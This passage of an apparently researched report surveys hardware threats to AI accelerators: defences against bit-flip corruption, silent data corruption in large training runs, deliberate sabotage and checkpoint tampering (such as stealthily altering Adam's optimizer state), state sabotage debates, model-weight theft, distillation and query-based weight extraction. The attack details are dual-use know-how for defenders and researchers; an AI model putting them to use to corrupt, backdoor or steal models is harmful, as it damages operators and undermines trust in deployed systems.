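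Repeating the step d times spreads an activation over 2ᵈ positions and divides its size by √(2ᵈ). After 12 steps, an activation of 6 contributes 0.094 at each of 4,096 positions. The software transforms the weights once, before deployment, and the activations during each inference. Large activations get the most steps, which limits the computation.

With the defence, none of the four models failed in 1,000 trials each at a 0.03% chance of a flip per bit. This is clear evidence that the defence works for Qwen2.5-7B, the only model that had failed in more than 0.2% of trials without it. For the other three, 1,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3%. The drop in worst perplexity is more convincing, with Llama-2-7B's falling from 934 to 6.4.

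Liu and Chen also repeated progressive bit search on the transformed weights of eight models. Without the defence, 2 to 18 flips were enough to raise perplexity above 100. With it, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98, while the other six models were still below that perplexity after 100 flips. QuaRot, an existing rotation method that makes models easier to quantize, did about as well on the five largest models, so rotation in general accounts for much of the benefit.

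In a stricter test, the attacker knew the exact rotation and had to flip between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate three known single-bit failures. Liu and Chen point out that an informed attacker could look for a different weakness, so these figures are not a minimum for every possible attack.

The tests covered only the 8-bit weights, not the scale factors, the normalization weights or the table of token entries. One known weakness is that the rotation does not protect the normalization weights, and CoarseHammer, described earlier, ruins language models mainly through them.

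The defence increased the time to process a prompt on an H200 by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate each new token by 0.5% to 9.8%. It needed less than 0.6% more storage. It never raises an alarm, so it can't cause false alarms, but it also gives an operator no warning of an attack.

### Locating and repairing damage

BitFlipScope searches for the damaged part of a model after a failure. A language model consists of blocks that each add to the activations. If the operator has no clean copy of the model, the software scales each block's contribution slightly up or down and measures how the loss changes on questions with known answers. Strengthening a damaged block makes the loss much higher, and weakening it makes the loss lower. Scaling a healthy block changes the loss little.

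Karamat and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in each of eight blocks, four in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, damaging one block at a time. The method identified the right block in all eight cases. It raised no false alarms on an undamaged 3B model, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The researchers then repaired the models by switching off the damaged block.

| Model | MMLU before the flip | After the flip | After switching off the block |
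|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

These are large improvements, but a model that has lost 10 to 13 percentage points is a stopgap. If the operator has a clean copy, BitFlipScope compares its activations with those of the corrupted model block by block, finds the altered weight and restores it exactly. Reloading the whole model would then be simpler, unless the copy has to be loaded over a slow network.

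The search without a clean copy took 256 passes through a set of test questions, which is too slow to run after every answer. LM-Fix can repair weights faster because it stores extra data in advance, equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size. From this data it can calculate the original values of up to 50 damaged weights in each layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues found this repair more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

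Karamat and colleagues did not test BitFlipScope against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might choose flips as in *TFL*, which limited side effects on MMLU questions. BitFlipScope used MMLU questions to measure the loss, so it might not detect these flips.

### Detectors built into the hardware

BARE-AI adds counters to an accelerator that record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share close to zero. A classifier compares these statistics with those from a clean model. In software tests on two image classifiers, BARE-AI detected 91.3% of single random bit flips, with 4.2% false alarms. If that false-alarm rate applied to each request, a service with 1,000 requests an hour would get 42 false alarms an hour. Rahaman and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the monitored statistics normal, and BARE-AI detected at least 93.8% of them.

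They estimate that the added circuits would increase the chip's area by less than 4%, its energy use by less than 3% and its response time by about 10%. These estimates are for a classifier small enough to fit on the chip, but nobody has measured how well it detects attacks. The detection rates come from three much larger classifiers working together.

BARE-AI's repair resets unusual weights to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, but raised Llama-3.2-1B's only from 22% to 27%, compared with its 67.3% before the attack. For what appears to be the same attack of 100 sign flips on ResNet-18, the paper reports 46.9% accuracy after repair in one place and 94.1% in another.

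*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) presents UniGuard, which monitors power use to detect attacks. It puts a voltage sensor like the one in *MERCURY* beside an accelerator on an FPGA and trains a neural network to recognise attacks from a single trace. UniGuard was 94.0% accurate overall and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal inferences. The sensor took up less than 0.5% of the FPGA's logic and did not interfere with the model.

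These attacks used altered images, models with hidden triggers and queries meant to copy a model. Yan and colleagues did not test bit flips, so the result is not evidence that UniGuard can detect corrupted weights. They did test an attacker who repeatedly adjusted an image to make its power trace look normal, and almost every attempt failed. But the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255 of its range, so a less restricted attacker might succeed more often.

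### Attackers who know the defence

| Defence | Random flips | Chosen flips | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Every model failed at a 0.03% flip rate | About 9.5 of 10 detected in ResNet-18 | Succeeded with two flips |
| LM-Fix | 91.1% to 99.8% of single flips detected | All detected in two attacks | Not tested |
| Matrix-product check | 76% of single exponent flips in the product detected | Not tested | Not tested |
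| *Rotated Robustness* | No failures in 4,000 trials | Withstood 78 to at least 100 flips | Needed 1,906 to 12,197 flips to recreate known failures |
| BitFlipScope | Not tested | Right block found in all eight cases | Not tested |
| BARE-AI | 91.3% of single flips detected | 74% to 98% detected | At least 93.8% detected, on image classifiers only |

Some entries in the last column are more demanding than others. Li and colleagues withheld RADAR's key from their attacker, and the defence failed only when Liu and Chen revealed everything to theirs. An attacker who can read all of a GPU's memory may well find a key that software keeps there, so Liu and Chen's stricter assumption is reasonable unless the key stays inside the chip.

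An attack can be more effective on a defended model than on an undefended one if the attacker knows about the defence. A design called SDN adds extra classifiers to an image model's middle layers, which serve as exits where the model can answer before it reaches the last layer. Corrupting only the last layer then leaves many answers unaffected. *Aegis* (2023) reports that attackers who also flipped bits in the extra classifiers defeated SDN, and that under one of these attacks SDN was more vulnerable than a model with no defence. Aegis spreads its answers evenly over the exits, so an attacker has to corrupt more of them, and it resisted the attacks better in the same tests.

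## Hardware errors in working data centres and training runs

Accelerators also produce wrong numbers by accident, and the companies that run thousands of them record how often this happens. Most of these records come from training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. An error in any chip can stop the run or change the model.

### How often training runs stop

The best-known record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Hardware caused 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which occurred about every three hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions.

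Tom's Hardware reported that faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and their HBM3 memory caused half of the failures. Readers commenting below the article quote a breakdown that lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, 72 from HBM3 memory and six from silent data corruption.

Meta's hardware failures came about every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the interval as 2.78 hours, but that is the average time between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

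The table compares Meta's Llama 3 training run with two later runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and with a smaller cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). It leaves out planned restarts at Meta and ByteDance.

| Training run or cluster | GPUs | Period | Interruptions or failures | Average interval | GPU-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3.1 hours | 2,100 |
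| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion weights | 9,600 | 3 months | 155 | 14 hours | 5,600 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion weights | 9,600 | 1 month | 94 | 8 hours | 3,100 |
| Cluster of NVIDIA B200 GPUs | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 3.2 days | 1,600 |

The operators counted incidents differently, so the differences between rows may not reflect chip quality. *From Detection to Recovery* also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. Scaling the Llama 3 rate to a cluster of that size gives the same result.

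Many interruptions to training jobs have causes other than faulty chips. Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors reported by CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, made up 36% of the incidents, and restarts by engineers to change code or data made up 17%. CUDA errors can come from hardware or from bugs. Among jobs using more than 2,000 GPUs in one month, users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses.

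Only 0.3% of the incidents involved a result that was not a number (NaN), a common sign of silent corruption. These incidents took 71 minutes on average to resolve in the two large runs, compared with ten seconds for a GPU memory error.

New types of chip can bring new faults. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's engineers report that the training-failure rate on AMD's MI350X has more than halved from its peak, but they don't give the rate itself. Silent data corruption was one of the problems they had to resolve.

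### How many chips give silent wrong results

Meta (2025) estimates that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand. Bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays used to affect about one in a million. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* gives 361 defective parts per million for Alibaba's cloud, or about one in 2,800.

ByteDance has published the most useful recent figures for GPUs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations during real training runs totalling 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents of silent corruption and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one faulty GPU in 300 per year, and one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

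Meta had six incidents during the Llama 3 run, or one every nine days, on a larger cluster. Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Per GPU, ByteDance's rate is almost twice Meta's, but its GPUs weren't necessarily worse, because Meta counted only corruption that interrupted training, while most of ByteDance's incidents set off no alarm for NaN or infinite values.

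Any such count is a minimum because it leaves out undetected errors. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms. After ByteDance installed its detector, other methods found only one further incident in its training runs. This suggests the detector missed few of the errors those methods can find.

Testing chips beforehand is less effective. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found about 70% of the faults at ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also based on work with ByteDance's GPUs, reports that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

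One reason is that a faulty chip may work correctly almost all the time. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Among the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some failed every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while the one that failed least often did so about once in 100 million repeats.

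Chips can also become faulty after passing their first tests. Zheng and colleagues found 25% of cases before the GPUs entered service, another 25% within two months and 40% after about a year. These shares come from a small number of GPUs, but they are a good reason to keep testing. Meta runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that becomes faulty just after a test could corrupt results for weeks unless another check catches it sooner.

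### What one wrong gradient does

When N accelerators train a model on different examples, each calculates its own gradient and the cluster uses the average. If one gradient is wrong by δ, the average is wrong by

δ / N

When gradients are averaged across 1,000 accelerators, an error on one accelerator as large as the gradient itself changes the average by only about 0.1%. But a flip in the top exponent bit turns a bfloat16 gradient of 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵, which is still about 3 × 10³² after division by 1,000.

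Training software usually limits such values with gradient clipping. If the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies every value in the gradient by τ/‖g‖. This makes the step smaller but doesn't remove the error. For example, if the threshold is 1 and one wrong value is a million, clipping reduces the wrong value to about 1 and the correct values to almost nothing.

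Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if the gradient's size is infinite, the clipping multiplier is zero and the cluster loses all its work on that step. The optimizer then changes the weights using only its record of earlier gradients.

That record can also preserve an error. Of Adam's two running averages for each weight, m follows the gradient g and v follows its square. With common settings, each step updates them as follows:

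m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

change in the weight = η × m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a normal step. Suppose gradients are not clipped and one is 1,000 times its normal size. Over the next few dozen steps, the weight moves by about 32η in the wrong direction. The spike also makes v about 1,000 times too large, so normal gradients move the weight only about 1/32 as far as they should. The excess in v takes about 6,900 steps to shrink to v's normal size.

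With clipping switched off, Altenbernd and colleagues observed the extreme case, in which one corrupted gradient made v infinite and training stalled because the affected weights stopped changing.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Most experiments simulate faults, but *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* studies real ones. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption and trained identical models on these and on healthy servers. The healthy servers always gave exactly the same results as each other, so any difference on a faulty server came from its faults.

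Error rates differed widely between servers. In one test, the worst server computed 2.9% of the values in the forward pass of its attention layers incorrectly, while three servers made no errors. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's size on the worst server, or 3.7% on the others.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss looked the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The weights drifted at similar rates on most faulty servers, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that a small error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the weights further apart.

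Training that takes a different path does not necessarily produce a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned (trained further) an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. On most faulty servers, the resulting model scored about as well as on a healthy one, and its answers differed no more than they did when the researchers changed the order of the training data.

The exception was one server, where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning and accuracy on a reading test was 0% instead of 90.8%. Similar jumps in the middle of training on other servers did no lasting harm, because the model had time to recover.

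These experiments used one server at a time, so no healthy servers diluted the errors. The measurements may also have made some faults rarer. One server seldom made errors when the researchers compared results after every part of a layer, which slowed the server down, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step.

Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in production. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in at least six of them, at different steps. A programming error would normally appear at the same step each time. They eventually traced the problem to a defective GPU.

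### Simulated faults and lasting damage

Simulations allow many more trials. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) completed 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models on 16 H100 GPUs, treating one GPU as faulty. They took the error patterns from a simulation of the H100's circuits. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model.

| Number format | Normal perplexity | Abnormal perplexity | Crashed |
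|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a damaged model without warning. A crash is better for an operator worried about hidden corruption.

Faults in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 model had near-normal perplexity, but the worst 5% had a perplexity of at least 192, compared with 28.5 without faults. Some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on two language tests, so an operator who watches only the loss could miss the damage.

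Tyagi and colleagues gave extra weight to single-bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a GPU's circuits in detail and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the errors that changed bits. Studies that rely on single-bit flips may therefore misjudge the damage from real defects.

Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps on one GPU. They caused a fault about once every 100 steps, and each fault lasted up to five steps. The faults raised the smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, which is about 12% higher perplexity. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps.

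They then added a detector that detects sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats any suspicious step. This brought the final loss back to normal and slowed training by only about 1%. They switched the fault off while repeating a step, but a faulty GPU might make another error.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models during training. Among errors in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage, even though they barely changed the loss at first. Queries and keys are the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. Errors in several other parts made the loss jump much more, but later training mostly repaired the damage.

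### Deliberate corruption of training

An attacker could cause the same kinds of error on purpose, for example with the voltage drops and pulses described earlier. *FooBaR* (2021) describes an attack that makes a processor skip instructions while it trains a neural network. The skipped instructions plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker can exploit once the network is in use. This is more practical than causing a fault at each inference, because the attacker needs access to the hardware only during training.

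The simulations of accidental faults also apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse. The attacker would have to cause errors often enough to degrade the model but rarely enough to escape notice. In a shorter test, Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often a fault occurred during 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
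| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Rare faults of this kind would therefore have little effect. If a step takes ten seconds, one fault a week affects one step in about 60,000. Errors in queries and keys might be more useful to an attacker, since they do lasting damage with little immediate effect. But Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of steps, using models with fewer than 140 million weights.

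### Tampering with checkpoints

An attacker who can change stored checkpoints doesn't need to disturb the chips. Changing only the working copy of the weights may have no effect, because training software can recreate it from the more precise master copy. Changing the master copy alters the model, but a large change would show in the loss soon after training restarts.

Changing Adam's averages is harder to notice because the restored model's answers stay exactly the same until the next update, so a tester would find nothing wrong. If v were 10,000 times too large for some weights, those weights would at first learn 100 times more slowly, and the excess would take about 9,200 steps to shrink to v's normal size. If v were zero, the next step could be about 32 times too large, which would be more likely to cause a visible jump in the loss. These figures are calculated from Adam's formulas, not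 measured in an attack on a real run.

A cryptographic checksum taken when the software saves a checkpoint can reveal later tampering, but not numbers that were already wrong. Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes the damage only if it was saved before the corruption. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects one step in 10,000 could spoil ten or more checkpoints before engineers notice it.

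### Could states secretly sabotage rivals' training?

Some strategists expect governments to use sabotage to slow rival AI projects. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* describes a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage would deter countries from racing to build AI far more capable than humans, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

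*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* summarises the argument that AI infrastructure is easier to attack than to defend because it is expensive, exposed and slow to replace. This is one reason to expect sabotage, and there are also precedents. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* describes how the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software containing a hidden Trojan in the early 1980s.

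ByteDance's experience suggests that secret sabotage could waste a lot of a rival's time. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers tend to blame silent corruption on software and may spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. The usual way to find a faulty GPU is to repeat the work, but they estimate that if the fault visibly affects one step in 10,000, this would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run. An attacker who could imitate such a fault could also blame it on the hardware, because real chips fail in the same way.

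But delaying a project is much easier than stopping it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress, and argues that the limits on AI development that would trigger sabotage if crossed are unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the difficulty of observing rivals' progress is a bigger problem for MAIM than its proponents acknowledge.

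Better detection also gives attackers less reason to attempt sabotage. Zheng and colleagues' newer system resumes training within an hour of isolating the faulty part of the cluster, then identifies the defective GPU offline within another hour. Lei and colleagues' detector slowed training by only 0.86%. Neither team tested its system against an attacker, but both systems make it harder to pass off repeated corruption as a software bug.

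Sabotage could delay a project even if the victim believed its chips had failed by accident, but it would deter the victim only if the victim learned or suspected who was responsible. The evidence supports the view that a state with access to a training cluster could cause costly delays, but it doesn't establish that the state could secretly hold back a determined rival for years.

### What accident records can reveal about attacks

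Investigators can use records of accidental errors to estimate the normal rate. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 3.7 incidents of silent corruption in 30 days. If incidents are independent, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about two, so an attacker who added one incident a month would be hard to spot. Even an operator who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 15 months of records before the expected excess reached two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion.

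The pattern of errors may be a better sign of an attack than their number. All the silent corruption that Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects and recurred on the same GPUs. Errors that moved between healthy GPUs, or always struck the same part of a model, would be suspicious. But finding no fault when testing a GPU wouldn't prove that someone had attacked it, since some defective GPUs fail only once in 100 million repeats.

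The records are much less useful for estimating how much damage an attacker could do. Accidental faults occur wherever a chip is weak, while an attacker can choose the moment, the layer and the size of the error. An attacker who knows that the operator watches for NaN values and jumps in the loss can avoid causing either. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* argues that corruption nobody counts does the most damage.

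## Reported thefts, security notices and expert assessments

Deliberate attacks are much less well documented than accidental errors. In the best-documented thefts of AI models and technology, people copied files they already had access to or used someone else's access. None of these cases involved a probe, a flipped bit or a malicious circuit, and none involved degrading a working model through its accelerator. Eclypsium's chest-pain answer came from a demonstration in which the researchers altered the model themselves.

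NVIDIA issued its Rowhammer notices, and vendors fixed LeftoverLocals, after researchers disclosed the weaknesses. The notices and fixes confirm that the weaknesses existed, but not that criminals had used them.

### Leaked weights and stolen access

The leaks that RAND counted in 2024 involved Meta and the French company Mistral. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a Mistral model. Both companies had already given outsiders the weights, so the leakers only had to copy them.

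Other intruders got inside AI companies or reached their models without a reported theft of weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Being able to query a model gives an intruder much less than having its weights, because the owner can cut off access.

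Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft blog post about the model. The files were at public web addresses, so no break-in was needed to reach them.

The real break-in on RAND's list that came closest to the accelerators involved Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. Flaws in this software let attackers tamper with models, read sensitive data and use the victims' computing power to mine cryptocurrency, so they did not need to attack the chips.

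### The Google engineer who took chip designs

The best-documented prosecution is for stealing information about accelerators, not for attacking one. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

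In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

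On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the additional fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

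Prosecutors described a plan to build a rival machine, although chip designs could also help someone plan a hardware attack. The charges did not concern model weights. The case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable hardware secrets without special equipment. It also shows that a poorly organised thief can keep copying for almost a year.

### Copying a model through its public interface

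A competitor can imitate a model without entering the owner's systems at all. In distillation, the copier sends a model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce them. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the copy gives to each token of the original's answer. If the copy gives the next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the total. Training that raises the probability to 0.8 reduces this to 0.22. Some services also return the original model's probabilities for several possible tokens, which gives the copier more information per question.

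Distillation produces a different model that behaves similarly on the kinds of question the copier asked. It has its own weights and often its own design, and may do worse on other questions. The copier also has to pay for training, usually starting from an existing model, whereas a thief with the original weights can run the model immediately. A distilled copy also would not directly reveal which bits to flip in the original.

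In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing the same to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would not look unusual for a business customer. These figures are informative but not independent, because Anthropic counted the exchanges from its own records and competes with all three companies.

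Ordinary queries can also reveal some of a model's actual weights. RAND cites researchers who used such queries to extract one matrix from several OpenAI models. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand activations into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. An attacker with enough scores can work out the layer's width and its weights, up to a change of coordinates. The method doesn't work on earlier layers, because users never see their outputs in this simple form. RAND's experts rated extracting a whole model through queries as anything from very easy to obviously infeasible.

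### Alleged backdoors in exported chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator said American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

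NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden off switch would help hackers.

The regulator published no circuit analysis, firmware or recorded network traffic with its summons. American proposals to add tracking are weak evidence that the H20 already had it, and might even suggest the opposite. NVIDIA's denial isn't independent evidence, and outsiders would struggle to check it because much of the design and firmware is secret.

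Exported equipment has contained backdoors before. RAND recounts that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened its products. It also describes an export version of the TETRA police-radio standard that limited keys to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. That weakness dated from 1995 and became public only in 2023. These cases make the suspicion about AI chips reasonable, but they are not evidence that any particular chip has a backdoor.

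The alleged functions would also do less than the attacks studied in laboratories. A location report does not copy weights, and a remote shutdown stops a service without making its answers wrong. An operator could block a remote command by isolating the machines from outside networks, but this would not stop a hardware Trojan triggered by a user's prompt.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

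RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is an influential expert assessment of how someone might steal a model. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Several involve hardware, including side channels, physical access to servers, breaking into tamper-resistant devices and compromised suppliers. Others include bribery, stolen passwords, unpatched software and forgotten copies of the weights.

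The study gives real examples of physical intrusion, though not of stolen AI models. Thieves broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners attached keystroke recorders to computers at a London bank. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. An attacker who gets near the machines may therefore have simpler options than measuring their emissions.

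RAND notes that many experts think side channels are too slow to leak a large model's weights directly. A side channel could instead reveal the key that decrypts them. A 140-gigabyte model has about 4.4 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key, so an attacker can obtain the key even through a very slow leak. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which someone could take from storage by other means.

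The study also defines five security levels (SL), each aimed at a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical and hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data centre and processors with built-in protection against malicious code |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attackers | Guarded data centres and records of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Searches for intruders and unauthorised devices, and careful choice of hardware suppliers |
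| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, protection against the simplest attacks on emissions, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Noise and time delays against side channels, mathematical verification of key hardware, and a completely isolated network |

The levels include physical security from the lowest up, but protection against side channels only from SL4. The levels cover only theft, so a system could meet SL5 without being tested for corrupted weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes separate levels for protection against tampering, two of them modelled on SL4 and SL5.

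### What laboratories and governments have adopted

AI companies have adopted parts of RAND's scale but rarely promise its upper levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies that include information security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though this is one newsletter's estimate, not an audit result.

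Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if other companies match them. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can, for example, replace its entire research staff, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone.

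The argument about competitors has some force, since a company that paused could lose influence over less careful rivals. But the incentive to steal a model depends on what the model can do, not on what rivals have promised. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

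Governments have mostly produced codes and drafts. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI commits signatories to adequate cybersecurity for both models and physical infrastructure, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). In the United States, NIST has released a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate standard for SL5.

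Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover hardware in the most detail in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They call for shielded racks, encrypted links between accelerators, tamper protection around the chips and memory that hold unencrypted data, and a physical limit on the speed of the connection out of each protected area.

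Current accelerators do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point to the two gaps that interposers exploit: NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the host's processor to isolate its memory, and chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

Experts disagree about how soon anyone could reach SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that companies could build SL5 centres for running finished models with existing technology. The SL5 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic's safety roadmap (2026) expresses doubt that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. These views conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's design accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those limits might suit an emergency service but would severely hamper a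 company that trains new models every few months.

### What the records leave out

To bring a case, prosecutors need a victim who noticed the theft and evidence they can present in court. Ding's uploads linked the files to his own account, but measuring a chip's emissions would leave no such trail. Court records would therefore include more thefts over computer networks than hardware attacks, even if the two were equally common.

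Victims may also stay silent to protect their reputation or an investigation. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Their accounts don't show how many of those undisclosed attacks, if any, involved accelerators.

Expert scores can't fill that gap. RAND rated each attack route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed, usually against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND describes the final scores as a conceptual centre of their opinions, not a mathematical average. Side channels were among the routes they disagreed on most. Some experts thought SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

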